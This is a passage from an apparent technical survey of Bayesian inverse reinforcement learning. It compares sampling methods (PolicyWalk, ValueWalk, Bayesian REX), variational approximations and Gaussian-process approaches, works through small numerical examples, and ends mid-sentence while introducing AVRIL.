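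In the two-state world from the previous section, the reward is 0 in A and 1 in B. Suppose an observer has seen 100 choices in each state, 71 of them for the better action. PolicyWalk proposes lowering B's reward to 0.9. Under the current policy, the value of B falls from 10 to 9 and that of A from 9 to 8.1. Staying in A would be worth 7.29 and leaving B 8.19, so the policy is still optimal and step 4 changes nothing. The advantage of the better action shrinks from 0.9 to 0.81 in both states, which makes the observed choices 0.86 times as probable. With a uniform prior, PolicyWalk therefore accepts the proposal 86% of the time. Changing one reward changed all four action values, so the sampler cannot update the likelihood one state at a time.

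Ramachandran and Amir prove that, for $N$ states and a uniform prior between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, PolicyWalk comes within an error $\epsilon$ of the posterior in $O(N^2\log(1/\epsilon))$ steps. The proof requires $R_{\max}$ to shrink in proportion to $1/N$, because the underlying bound contains a factor $e^{2b}$ with $b = 2\beta N R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. If $R_{\max}$ stays fixed, the bound grows exponentially with the number of states.

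The limit on $R_{\max}$ changes the assumed demonstrator. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that the limit is not really a restriction, since the rewards can be scaled back up afterwards without changing the optimal policy. But with 100 states, $R_{\max} = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, every action value lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so a demonstrator with $\beta = 1$ picks the better of two actions at most 55% of the time. At $\beta = 1$, $b$ is already 20, and $e^{2b}$, a factor in the running-time bound, is about $2\times10^{17}$. Raising $\beta$ to make the demonstrator competent raises $b$ by the same factor. The proof also omits the denominator of the likelihood and counts only as many observed choices as there are states. It therefore does not show that PolicyWalk is fast for a competent demonstrator in a large world.

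### What thousands of planning runs cost

A sampler needs many proposals because neighbouring samples are nearly identical. For the three-by-three grid described earlier, Bajgar and colleagues drew a million PolicyWalk samples. With only 10,000 proposals and one planning run each, the job takes ten seconds if planning takes a millisecond, as it might in a tiny grid, and about a week if planning takes a minute. For Atari video games, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* that one standard Bayesian IRL sample takes more than ten hours of training on a GPU. At that rate, 10,000 proposals would take over eleven years. Extra machines give limited help because each step of the walk starts from the result of the last one.

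*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026), which infers several reward functions from a mixed group of demonstrators, still cites planning inside each sample as the reason MCMC requires so much computation. The amount of computation also grows with the number of groups.

### Cheaper methods and what they give up

Finding only the most probable reward, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, saves time. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) searches for it by gradient ascent on the posterior, whose gradient exists almost everywhere because $Q^*$ is a convex function of the rewards. The algorithm stores each optimal policy it finds, along with the region of rewards for which that policy is optimal. When a new reward falls in a stored region, the algorithm skips planning, which made it 1.5 to 4.2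 times faster. It still has to plan whenever it enters a new region, and it may stop at a local maximum.

Choi and Kim also prefer the posterior's peak, the MAP estimate, because of the problem with the posterior mean described in the first section. In a chain of five states, they centred the priors for the two unknown rewards on the true values of 0.1 and 1, yet the posterior mean led to a wrong action in the leftmost state. This happened partly because they also confined rewards to between 0 and 1, which moved the prior means to about 0.47 and 0.54. On larger grids, their MAP estimates usually led to better policies than the posterior mean. With a uniform prior, however, the posterior mean was closer to the true reward weights in all four settings where they could compute both. A MAP estimate is also a single point, so it cannot show which other rewards remain plausible.

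Another option is to infer fewer rewards. How and Michini (2012), in *Improving the efficiency of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, concentrate the inference on states similar to those the demonstrator visited, and report much faster convergence with no loss of solution quality. Their method suits large worlds in which the demonstrations cover a small area. It does not infer rewards elsewhere, though the states a demonstrator avoids can also be informative. In the three-by-three grid, the demonstrator never enters the square with a reward of −30, and the full posterior gives a probability of nearly 1 that this square is worse than the two below it.

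Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, replace the likelihood itself. They assume a set of training tasks for which the rewards are known, and estimate how probable a state and action are under a new reward $r$ from the training examples $(s_j,a_j,r_j)$:

$$\hat p(s,a\mid r) = \sum_j K\bigl((s,a),(s_j,a_j)\bigr)\,\frac{K'(r,r_j)}{\sum_l K'(r,r_l)}.$$

The kernels $K$ and $K'$ are similarity measures that fall off with distance, so training examples with rewards close to $r$ count most. This is kernel density estimation and does not use $Q^*$. As the training data and the new demonstrations both grow without limit, the posterior concentrates on the set of rewards that explain the behaviour equally well, provided the training rewards cover the space well enough.

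The difficulty is covering the space of reward functions. On a five-by-five grid with 25 separate rewards, the estimate had errors in some states. For a ten-by-ten grid, Mandyam and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of the two coordinates, which left two numbers to infer instead of 100. For a simulated sepsis patient, they compressed 46 measurements and the treatment into three features. The method also needs demonstrations for each training reward, so someone has to collect them or generate them by planning beforehand.

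Brown and colleagues avoid planning by using a different kind of evidence. Their method, Bayesian REX, takes demonstrations ranked from worse to better. It represents the reward of a state as a weighted sum of features, $w^\top\phi(s)$, so the total reward of a trajectory $\tau$ is $w^\top\Phi_\tau$, where $\Phi_\tau$ adds up the features along the way. The probability that trajectory $j$ ranks above trajectory $i$ is then

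$$\frac{\exp(\beta\,w^\top\Phi_{\tau_j})}{\exp(\beta\,w^\top\Phi_{\tau_i})+\exp(\beta\,w^\top\Phi_{\tau_j})}.$$

The formula only adds up the rewards along trajectories that have already happened, so it doesn't require computing the best action. The feature totals do not depend on $w$, so the program computes them once. With 12 ranked demonstrations, which form 66 pairs, Bayesian REX drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop. That is 3 milliseconds per sample, about 12 million times faster than ten hours per sample, though the two methods sample from different posteriors.

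The samples helped identify bad policies. In the game Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing had a true score of zero but the highest average predicted return, 102.5 against 57.6 for the best of four trained agents, because the learned reward favoured long games. The samples showed that the idle policy was risky, since its predicted return at the fifth percentile was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the trained agent.

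In exchange, Bayesian REX needs rankings, and its posterior covers only the weights $w$. A neural network learns the 64 features beforehand and then stays fixed, so the posterior omits any uncertainty about the features. Brown and colleagues also tested the method on small grids with optimal demonstrations and no rankings. The researchers generated rankings for Bayesian REX by treating random behaviour as worse than the demonstrations. With more than five demonstrations, ordinary Bayesian IRL did significantly better than Bayesian REX.

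### ValueWalk: sampling values instead of rewards

ValueWalk (Bajgar et al., 2024) keeps the original likelihood and the full posterior, but it proposes action values $Q^*$ first and then computes the reward that would have produced them. This computation needs no planning, only the subtraction shown in the first section. In the two-state world, proposing values of 8.1 and 9 for the actions in A and 10 and 9.1 for those in B gives rewards of $8.1 - 0.9\times9 = 0$, $9 - 0.9\times10 = 0$, $10 - 0.9\times10 = 1$ and $9.1 - 0.9\times9 = 1$. Any set of action values corresponds to exactly one reward function $r(s,a)$, so no proposal is inconsistent.

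For a finite world with known dynamics, ValueWalk evaluates a proposal $Q$ as follows:

1. Find the best action in each state, and build the matrix $\bar P$ of probabilities of moving from each state-action pair to the next state and its best action.
2. Compute the reward, $r = (I-\gamma\bar P)\,Q$.
3. Evaluate the prior at this reward and multiply it by the determinant $\det(I-\gamma\bar P)$.
4. Evaluate the likelihood directly from $Q$, and multiply the two.

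The determinant converts a density over rewards into a density over action values. In a world with one state and one action, $r = 0.1\,Q$ at $\gamma = 0.9$, so a reward interval of width 0.1 maps to a value interval of width 1, and the density falls to a tenth. The determinant changes only when the best actions change, so the program can store it between steps. Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving it out made no significant difference to their samples. If the reward depends only on the state, ValueWalk samples one value per state instead, so that there are as many values as rewards.

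Every step of the calculation can be differentiated once a smooth approximation replaces the choice of the best action. ValueWalk can therefore use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which follows the slope of the posterior to make long moves that still land in probable regions. PolicyWalk doesn't use the slope, so long moves would often be rejected, and the short moves it makes instead produce nearly identical samples.

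Bajgar and colleagues prove that rewards sampled this way follow the correct posterior in the long run. On the three-by-three grid, ValueWalk and PolicyWalk showed no significant difference in the distribution of any of the nine rewards. They also ran PolicyWalk with HMC to separate the two sources of speed. The table gives the seconds each method needed per effective sample, the equivalent of one independent draw.

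| Method | 3×3 grid (9 states) | 6×6 grid (36 states) | 12×12 grid (144 states) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with HMC | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

At 144 states, ValueWalk is 320 times faster than PolicyWalk. HMC accounts for a factor of 13, and sampling values instead of rewards accounts for the remaining factor of 24. A thousand effective samples would take about 13 minutes instead of 68 hours.

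*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) similarly reverses the computation for groups of agents. It first infers a posterior over their policies, then derives the reward posterior from it.

### How far sampling reaches

ValueWalk cannot store a value for every state in a continuous world, so it samples the parameters of a small neural network that computes $Q$. Bajgar and colleagues tested this version on three simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a double pendulum and landing a spacecraft. Their largest network had two layers of 24 units. Sampling took between 2 and 19 hours, whereas AVRIL, a variational method covered in a later section, took one to five minutes. But ValueWalk needed fewer demonstrations than AVRIL to come close to the demonstrator's performance.

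Even without the planning problem, a sampler must explore a space with many dimensions, and the ambiguity described in the previous section makes this harder. In the two-state world, 10,000 choices per state determine the difference between a state's two action values to within about 0.02. Their overall level remains as uncertain as the prior allows, with a standard deviation of about 5 for the value of B. A sampler with steps small enough for the narrow direction needs hundreds of them to cross the wide one. Rescaling the directions can help, but only the step size was tuned in the ValueWalk runs on the control tasks. Larger networks add more directions, and each step must evaluate the demonstrations and the prior again. In their 2026 paper, Bajgar and colleagues list this poor scaling as a reason for using variational inference in QVIRL, which approximates the distribution over $Q^*$.

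ValueWalk is still useful as a reference because it does not assume a particular shape for the posterior. On the three-by-three grid, its samples formed skewed distributions with sharp edges, and some rewards were tightly correlated. Independent Gaussians would therefore approximate this posterior poorly, and a researcher can use the samples to measure the size of the error.

The reference is most trustworthy in small, finite worlds, where the calculation is exact apart from the smoothing and researchers can check whether separate runs agree. The continuous version estimates the next state's value from a single observed transition and omits the determinant, so its samples are approximate. The 2026 comparison between QVIRL and ValueWalk therefore uses gridworlds. The same paper has no exact posterior to compare with for its Atari games.

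## Approximating the posterior by optimisation

Variational inference replaces the sampler's random walk with a search for the member $q(r)$ of a simpler family that is closest to the reward posterior. After optimisation, drawing a reward from $q$ takes almost no computation. However, $q$ is restricted to the shapes in its family, so unlike with MCMC, more computing time does not remove the remaining error.

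### The evidence lower bound

The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(r)\,\|\,p(r\mid\mathcal{D})\bigr) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\log q(r) - \log p(r\mid\mathcal{D})\bigr],$$

which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. We can't evaluate it directly because it contains the posterior we are trying to find. But Bayes' theorem says that $\log p(r\mid\mathcal{D}) = \log p(\mathcal{D}\mid r) + \log p(r) - \log p(\mathcal{D})$, and substituting this gives

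$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(r)\,\|\,p(r\mid\mathcal{D})\bigr) = \log p(\mathcal{D}) - \Bigl\{\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid r)\bigr] - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(r)\,\|\,p(r)\bigr)\Bigr\}.$$

The expression in braces is the evidence lower bound (ELBO). The "evidence" is $p(\mathcal{D})$, and because the divergence on the left is never negative, the ELBO cannot exceed $\log p(\mathcal{D})$. The evidence does not depend on $q$, so raising the ELBO lowers the divergence by the same amount. The optimisation therefore does not require computing the integral over all reward functions, which was one of the two obstacles in the previous section.

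The first term of the ELBO is the expected log-likelihood. For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\Bigl[\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}} \Bigl(\beta Q^*(s,a) - \log\sum_{a'}\exp(\beta Q^*(s,a'))\Bigr)\Bigr],$$

and it is high when rewards drawn from $q$ predict the demonstrator's choices well. On its own, this term would push $q$ to concentrate on the best-fitting rewards. The second term, the divergence from the prior, prevents that. If a reward has a standard Gaussian prior and $q$ gives it mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, its divergence is $\tfrac12(\mu^2 + s^2 - 1 - \ln s^2)$. The $\mu^2$ pulls the mean towards zero, and $-\ln s^2$ grows without limit as the variance shrinks, so $q$ cannot collapse to a point.

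The likelihood term is flat in directions about which the demonstrations give no information, such as the sum of the two rewards in the two-action example. Only the prior term matters in those directions, so the best $q$ keeps the prior's full width there, as the exact posterior does. This requires a family that contains distributions that are narrow in one direction and wide in another.

### Gradients and the return of planning

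To climb the ELBO, the optimiser needs its gradient with respect to the parameters of $q$. The expectation is over $q$ itself, so changing the parameters changes which rewards come up. The reparameterisation trick separates the randomness from the parameters by writing each sampled reward as

$$r_i = \mu_i + s_i\,\varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

For a given draw of $\varepsilon$, the reward is a deterministic function of $\mu$ and $s$, and the chain rule gives the gradient. Averaging this gradient over several draws estimates the gradient of the expectation.

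In the two-action example, the demonstrator took action 1 eight times out of ten. If $q$ starts equal to the prior and the draw is $\varepsilon = (0.5, -0.3)$, the sampled rewards are 0.5 and −0.3. Their difference is 0.8, so the model predicts action 1 with probability 0.69. The log-likelihood has slope $8 - 10\times0.69 = 1.1$ in $r_1$, so the gradient for $\mu_1$ is 1.1 and the gradient for $s_1$ is $1.1\times0.5 = 0.55$. The gradient for $\mu_1$ has the right sign, since $r_1$ should rise. The gradient for $s_1$ would widen $q$, although its average over all draws is about −1.8, which would narrow $q$. Gradients from single draws are noisy, so a practical method takes many small steps.

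This example avoids the second obstacle from the previous section because $Q^*$ equals the reward. In general, the slope of the log-likelihood for one observed choice is

$$\frac{\partial \log p(a\mid s,r)}{\partial r} = \beta\Bigl[\frac{\partial Q^*(s,a)}{\partial r} - \sum_{a'}p(a'\mid s,r)\,\frac{\partial Q^*(s,a')}{\partial r}\Bigr].$$

So for every sampled reward, we need $Q^*$ to calculate the probabilities, and we also need the derivative of $Q^*$ with respect to the reward. This means the optimisation loop again has to include planning.

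In a small world with known dynamics, the derivative is easy to compute once planning is done. It is the expected discounted number of times an agent acting optimally will collect the reward in question, and it is undefined only where two actions tie for best. In the two-state world, raising the reward for staying in B by one unit raises the value of switching from A to B by 9 and the value of staying in A by 8.1. At the true reward the demonstrator stays in A 29% of the time, so one observed switch adds $0.29\times(9-8.1) = 0.26$ to the slope.

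This saves no compute over sampling if planning is the bottleneck. A thousand optimisation steps with ten sampled rewards each would need 10,000 planning runs, as many as the 10,000 MCMC proposals in the previous section, but the ten runs within a step can run in parallel.

In a large environment, the planner is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. As Chan and van der Schaar point out, the method would then need $Q^*$ as a smooth function of the reward, which is harder to obtain than the values for a single reward. Differentiating through the planner would mean backpropagating through all of its training updates, which grow in number with the complexity of the environment. Chan and van der Schaar's method, AVRIL, instead learns one value function alongside the reward distribution, while QVIRL learns a distribution over $Q^*$ and derives rewards from it.

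A different shortcut, used by Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024) in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r(s,a) = \nu(s,a)^\top\omega$. The value of a policy is then $\Psi^\pi(s,a)^\top\omega$, where the "successor features" $\Psi^\pi$ are the expected discounted totals of the features under that policy. When the weights change, the policy's new value can be computed with a dot product instead of another planning run. This is exact as long as the policy stays the same. But the optimal policy can change with the weights, and successor features computed for the old policy then give the wrong $Q^*$.

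### Choosing the approximating family

The choice that needs the least computation is a factorised Gaussian, which gives each reward its own mean and variance and treats all rewards as independent. With 100 unknown rewards, it has 200 parameters. A full-covariance Gaussian has 5,150 because it also stores a covariance for every pair. With 10,000 rewards, the factorised Gaussian has 20,000 parameters and the full-covariance Gaussian has about 50 million.

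Reparameterisation also works for the full-covariance Gaussian. The sample becomes $r = \mu + L\varepsilon$, where $L$ is a lower-triangular matrix and the covariance is $LL^\top$. In the two-action example, the best Gaussian of this kind gives the difference between the rewards a mean of 1.16 and a variance of 0.44. The exact values are 1.16 and 0.45, so the Gaussian shape introduces very little error here. The Laplace approximation is a simpler method that also keeps the covariances. It fits a Gaussian at the posterior's peak using only the slope and curvature there, so it is slightly less accurate, with a mean of 1.08 and a variance of 0.42. Vuorio and colleagues use this method for their posterior over reward weights.

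A Gaussian process can supply covariances without storing one for every pair of states. The researcher picks a small set of representative states, the inducing points, and fits a mean $m$ and covariance $S$ for their rewards $u$ only. The prior then determines what $u$ implies for every other state. In the first section's example, two neighbouring states each have prior variance 1 and their covariance is 0.9. Suppose that one is an inducing point and that $q$ gives its reward a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.3. Its neighbour's reward then has mean $0.9\times2 = 1.8$ and variance

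$$(1 - 0.9^2) + 0.9^2\times0.3 = 0.19 + 0.24 = 0.43.$$

The 0.19 is the variance that would remain in the neighbour's reward if we knew $u$ exactly, and the 0.24 comes from not knowing $u$. Inducing points also save time, because a Gaussian process requires inverting a covariance matrix, and the time this takes grows with the cube of the matrix's size. Using 100 inducing points for a grid of 1,024 states makes the inversion about a thousand times faster.

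When the state space is continuous or very large, a neural network can produce the parameters of $q$. In AVRIL, an encoder network takes a state as input and outputs the mean and variance of its reward. This approach, called amortisation, trains one set of network weights instead of fitting separate parameters for each state, and the network can then produce a distribution for a state it has never seen. Similar states tend to get similar means and variances, but their rewards are not correlated under $q$ unless the variational family includes covariances. Without covariances, two neighbouring states might both get a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1, but learning that one reward is 2 would leave the distribution of the other unchanged.

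### What independence does to the two-action example

The two-action example is small enough to show what a factorised approximation loses. The calculation below is an illustration, not a published result.

Take the Gaussian at the posterior's peak as the target, so that every difference between $q$ and the target comes from the independence assumption. Write $h = n\,\sigma(d)(1-\sigma(d))$ for the curvature that $n$ choices contribute. At the peak after ten choices, $h \approx 1.89$. The priors contribute a curvature of 1 for each reward, so the inverse covariance matrix of the target is

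$$\Lambda = \begin{pmatrix} 1+h & -h \\ -h & 1+h \end{pmatrix}.$$

The best factorised Gaussian has the same means as the target. With the means in place, the part of the ELBO that depends on the variances $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$ is

$$\tfrac12\sum_i\bigl(\ln s_i^2 - \Lambda_{ii}\,s_i^2\bigr).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $s_i^2$ to zero gives $s_i^2 = 1/\Lambda_{ii}$. The target's own variances are the diagonal entries of $\Lambda^{-1}$. Therefore

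$$s_i^2 = \frac{1}{1+h} \approx 0.35, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(r_i) = \frac{1+h}{1+2h} \approx 0.60.$$

The smaller number is the variance $r_1$ would have if we already knew $r_2$. The factorised approximation makes us appear as certain about each reward as we would be if we knew the other.

Independence also forces the sum and the difference of the rewards to have the same variance, $2s_i^2 \approx 0.69$. In the target, the difference has a variance of 0.42, so the approximation is too uncertain about it. The sum has a variance of 2 in the target, the same as in the prior, because demonstrations reveal only the difference. The approximation is therefore far too certain about the sum.

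More demonstrations make this worse. As $n$ grows, so does $h$, and $1/(1+h)$ goes to 0 while $(1+h)/(1+2h)$ goes to one half. The table shows the variances when the demonstrator takes action 1 in 80% of the choices at every $n$.

| Choices | Each reward, factorised (target) | Sum, factorised (target) | Difference, factorised (target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 (0.60) | 0.69 (2) | 0.69 (0.42) |
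| 100 | 0.057 (0.51) | 0.11 (2) | 0.11 (0.059) |
| 1,000 | 0.0062 (0.50) | 0.012 (2) | 0.012 (0.0062) |

After 1,000 choices, the factorised Gaussian gives $r_1$ as $0.69 \pm 0.08$, while the target gives $0.69 \pm 0.71$. A true value of 1.5 would lie about one standard deviation from the mean under the target, but about ten under the factorised Gaussian. The error in the difference is milder, since the factorised Gaussian gives it a variance at most twice the correct value.

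The independence assumption causes this error, rather than the choice of target. Fitting the factorised Gaussian to the exact, skewed posterior after ten choices still gives each reward a variance of 0.37 instead of the correct 0.61. The divergence between $q$ and the target rises from 0.28 after ten choices to 2.2 after 1,000, but a user sees only the ELBO and cannot tell how far it lies below $\log p(\mathcal{D})$, which is unknown.

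A factorised approximation is good enough for choosing between these two actions, because the means are right and the difference is roughly right. But when the undetermined quantities matter, as in transfer to a new environment, the user needs the spread of the posterior as a warning, and a factorised approximation leaves out most of that spread.

Changing coordinates can fix the problem in this example. The sum and the difference are independent in the exact posterior, so a factorised Gaussian over them would be correct except that it would miss the skew. In a larger MDP, the undetermined directions are mixtures of immediate and future rewards that depend on the transition probabilities, and suitable coordinates are harder to find. Bajgar and colleagues therefore model the covariances of the action values explicitly in QVIRL. Their reasons are that adding a constant to all the values in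 a state does not change the likelihood, and that the Bellman equation links values along a trajectory.

### The direction of the divergence

The KL divergence is not symmetric. Maximising the ELBO minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, which is an average over $q$. The penalty is therefore severe when $q$ puts probability where the posterior has almost none, and small when $q$ misses a region that is plausible under the posterior. As a result, an approximation that cannot match the posterior's shape tends to be too narrow.

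The opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, averages over the posterior and penalises $q$ for giving low density to plausible rewards. In the two-action example, the best factorised Gaussian under this divergence exactly matches each reward's marginal variance under the posterior.

| Variance after ten choices | Target | Factorised, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ | Factorised, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ |
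|---|---|---|---|
| Each reward | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Sum | 2 | 0.69 | 1.21 |
| Difference | 0.42 | 0.69 | 1.21 |

This is better for someone who wants accurate error bars on individual rewards. But it still understates the uncertainty in the sum, and it now overstates the uncertainty in the difference by a factor of almost three, which makes the demonstrator's preference between the two actions look much weaker than it is. Neither direction can represent a correlation that the variational family excludes.

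Simulation offers a way to minimise $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ without having to sample from the posterior. *Fuse It or Lose It* (2023), a paper on simulation-based inference, describes how a neural network can learn the posterior from simulated pairs of parameters and data, without evaluating the likelihood. To apply this to IRL, a researcher would draw rewards from the prior, find the optimal values for each, simulate demonstrations and train a network to predict the reward distribution from them. All the planning would happen before the real demonstrations arrive.

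That still requires a lot of planning. *Likelihood-Free Inference with Deep Gaussian Processes* (2020) uses a related simulation method to infer five reward parameters, one for each colour of cell on a map. For every candidate setting of these parameters, its simulator trains a Q-learning agent for 8,000 episodes and records five trajectories. The method compares these with the observed behaviour using only three summaries: the number of turns, the number of steps and the reward. If each state had its own reward parameter, instead of all states sharing five, covering the prior would take many more simulated agents.

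### Particles and flows

Two more flexible families can represent skewed posteriors or posteriors with several peaks. A normalising flow starts from a simple random vector $z$ and passes it through an invertible function, $r = T(z)$. The density of the result is

$$q(r) = q_0(z)\,\bigl|\det J_T(z)\bigr|^{-1},$$

where $q_0$ is the density of $z$ and $J_T$ is the matrix of derivatives of $T$. If $T$ is linear, this is the full-covariance Gaussian again. If $T$ is a neural network, $q$ can bend and stretch to fit a posterior such as the one ValueWalk found on the three-by-three grid, with its sharp edges and correlated rewards.

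Stein variational gradient descent, which Liu and Wang introduced in *Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (2016), does without a formula for $q$. It represents the posterior by a set of $n$ candidate rewards, called particles, and moves each one by a small multiple of

$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\Bigl[k(r_j,r)\,\nabla_{r_j}\log p(r_j\mid\mathcal{D}) + \nabla_{r_j}k(r_j,r)\Bigr],$$

where $k$ is a similarity measure that falls off with distance. The first part moves particles towards rewards with high posterior probability. The second pushes nearby particles apart. In the two-action example, the particles would gather around a difference of about 1.1 and spread out along the sum, where there is little to pull them together except the prior. With a single particle there is nothing to push against, and the method reduces to finding the MAP estimate.

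No published work appears to apply either approach to reward posteriors with real experiments. The closest Stein method, *Stein Variational Policy Gradient* (2017), uses particles to represent different policies for a known reward. The review *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (2019) describes two uses of flows in reinforcement learning, neither of which models an unknown reward. One represents policies with continuous actions, and the other simulates unobserved states in imitation learning.

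Both families still require planning. The gradient of the log posterior contains the derivative of $Q^*$, so each update needs 100 planning runs for 100 particles, or one for each reward sampled from a flow. Applying either family to action values instead of rewards, as ValueWalk does for sampling, would avoid these runs.

### Gaussian process methods

The first methods to combine Gaussian processes with IRL had a different aim. They used the prior to find a good nonlinear reward function and mostly gave up the uncertainty. In GPIRL, which Levine, Popović and Koltun presented in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011), each state has features such as its distance to the nearest red object, and a Gaussian process maps features to rewards. The algorithm works as follows:

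1. Choose inducing points, usually the states in the demonstrations plus some random ones.
2. Guess their rewards $u$ and the kernel parameters, which include a weight for the relevance of each feature.
3. Set the reward of every state to its most likely value given $u$.
4. Solve the soft Bellman equation for these rewards and compute the likelihood of the demonstrations.
5. Adjust $u$ and the kernel parameters by gradient ascent on the likelihood times the prior, and return to step 3.

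The maximum-entropy model uses a soft Bellman equation, which has no hard maximum, so both planning and the likelihood are differentiable everywhere. But this requires assuming that the demonstrator is soft-optimal.

Step 3 removes one source of uncertainty, and the search for a single best $u$ removes the other. In the earlier example with two neighbouring states, GPIRL would keep the mean of 1.8 for the second reward and set both the 0.19 and the 0.24 to zero. GPIRL is therefore a MAP method. Levine and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion, and leave it to future work to use the uncertainty for cautious policies or to request demonstrations where the reward is unclear.

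The method worked well for finding a single reward. Levine and colleagues tested it on a 32-by-32 grid of coloured objects, where the reward was positive near both of two particular colours and negative near only one of them. With 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps each, it produced policies as good as those from the true reward. It also did better than earlier methods with human demonstrations in a driving simulator. They chose tasks that are hard for methods with linear rewards, and they expect the advantage to mostly disappear when good linear features are available.

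*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (Jin, Damianou and colleagues, 2015) adds a second layer, so that one Gaussian process turns the raw features into new ones and another maps those to rewards. This helps when similar states have very different rewards. In the paper's "binary world", every cell is red or blue, and a cell's reward is +1 if its three-by-three neighbourhood contains four blue cells, −1 if it contains five, and 0 otherwise. Changing a single colour can therefore flip the reward from +1 to −1. GPIRL and the deep version both did well in the world where the demonstrations took place, but the deep version did significantly better in new worlds with the same rule.

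The deep model needs variational inference because the learned features are unknown too. Jin and colleagues derive a lower bound on the evidence, as in the ELBO above, and choose an approximating distribution with separate parts. The part for the learned features has a Gaussian spread. The part for the rewards at the inducing points is a delta distribution, which puts all its probability on one value $\tilde f$. The terms of their bound that involve the reward directly are

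$$\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid \tilde r) + \log p(\tilde f),$$

where $\tilde r$ is the reward function that $\tilde f$ and the mean learned features imply. These are the log-likelihood and the log prior at a single reward, so for the rewards this is MAP estimation again. It also explains why the method can do without sampled rewards and needs only one planning run per step. When predicting rewards in a new world, Jin and colleagues replace the learned features with point estimates as well, because the full integral is too expensive. The user ends up with one reward function, and the experiments measure how well its policies perform, not whether any uncertainty is accurate.

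### Whether AVRIL was the only earlier variational method

Bajgar and colleagues say that their method, QVIRL, improves on "the only previous use of variational inference for Bayesian IRL", meaning AVRIL. This is wrong if we count every method that uses variational inference to learn a reward, because Jin and colleagues used a variational lower bound six years before AVRIL.

*CWAE-IRL* (Kusari, 2019) also came before AVRIL. It treats the reward itself as the hidden variable in a variational autoencoder, a neural network that fits a distribution over hidden variables by learning to reconstruct data. The network reconstructs the next state, given the current state and action. In the standard model, the next state carries no further information about the reward given those two, so Kusari's distribution does not approximate the posterior that Ramachandran and Amir defined.

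Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025) optimise an ELBO for a reward distribution in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which came between AVRIL and QVIRL. They assume that the reward for the same action in the same state varies between occasions, as a dopamine signal might. The spread of their distribution is meant to capture this variation, whereas a reward posterior describes an observer's uncertainty about a fixed function. They also replace the Boltzmann likelihood with a score for how well the demonstrator's distribution of returns compares with the learner's. The variational bound in *A Novel Variational Lower Bound for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gui and Doshi, 2023) concerns a variable that indicates whether behaviour is optimal, not a reward posterior.

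A narrower version of the claim holds. Apart from adaptations of AVRIL, none of these methods uses the Boltzmann likelihood of the demonstrator's choices to fit a non-degenerate distribution over a fixed, unknown reward function.

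## AVRIL: a reward distribution tied to one value function

Maximising the ELBO requires $Q^*$ and its derivative for every sampled reward. AVRIL (Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning) avoids this by training two networks together on the same data, one for the reward distribution and one for the action values. Chan and van der Schaar estimate that, without a separate planning step, training is faster than MCMC by a factor of roughly the number of samples MCMC would need. AVRIL also works offline, using only recorded behaviour, without transition probabilities or a simulator. This suits medicine, where researchers can't test arbitrary treatments on patients.

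### Two networks and a constraint

AVRIL splits each recorded trajectory into transitions $(s,a,s',a')$, each containing a state, the action taken there, the next state and the next action. The first network is the reward encoder from the previous section, which outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for the reward of each state, or of each state-action pair if the reward also depends on the action. The mean and variance define the Gaussian $q_\phi$, where $\phi$ stands for the encoder's parameters. The prior is a Gaussian process with mean 0 and variance 1.

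The second network, with parameters $\theta$, outputs an action value $Q_\theta(s,a)$ for every action. The Boltzmann formula turns these values into choice probabilities, so this network is also the imitating policy.

Nothing connects the two networks yet. Chan and van der Schaar connect them by running the Bellman equation backwards. For each transition, the Q-network implies a reward of

$$\delta_\theta = Q_\theta(s,a) - \gamma\,Q_\theta(s',a').$$

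In the two-state world, suppose the Q-network has learned the correct optimal values. If the demonstrator switches from A to B and then stays, the implied reward for switching is $9 - 0.9\times10 = 0$, which is correct. If the demonstrator switches to B and then leaves again, the implied reward is $9 - 0.9\times9.1 = 0.81$ instead of 0. The formula uses the demonstrator's actual next action, even when it is a mistake. Averaged over many transitions, the formula is therefore the Bellman equation for the demonstrator's own policy, and Chan and van der Schaar also use that policy's values in their likelihood. This differs slightly from the Boltzmann-rational model, which uses $Q^*$.

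The constraint is that the implied rewards must be likely under the encoder: the average of $-\log q_\phi(\delta_\theta)$ has to stay below some threshold. Turning the constraint into a weighted term gives the objective that AVRIL maximises,

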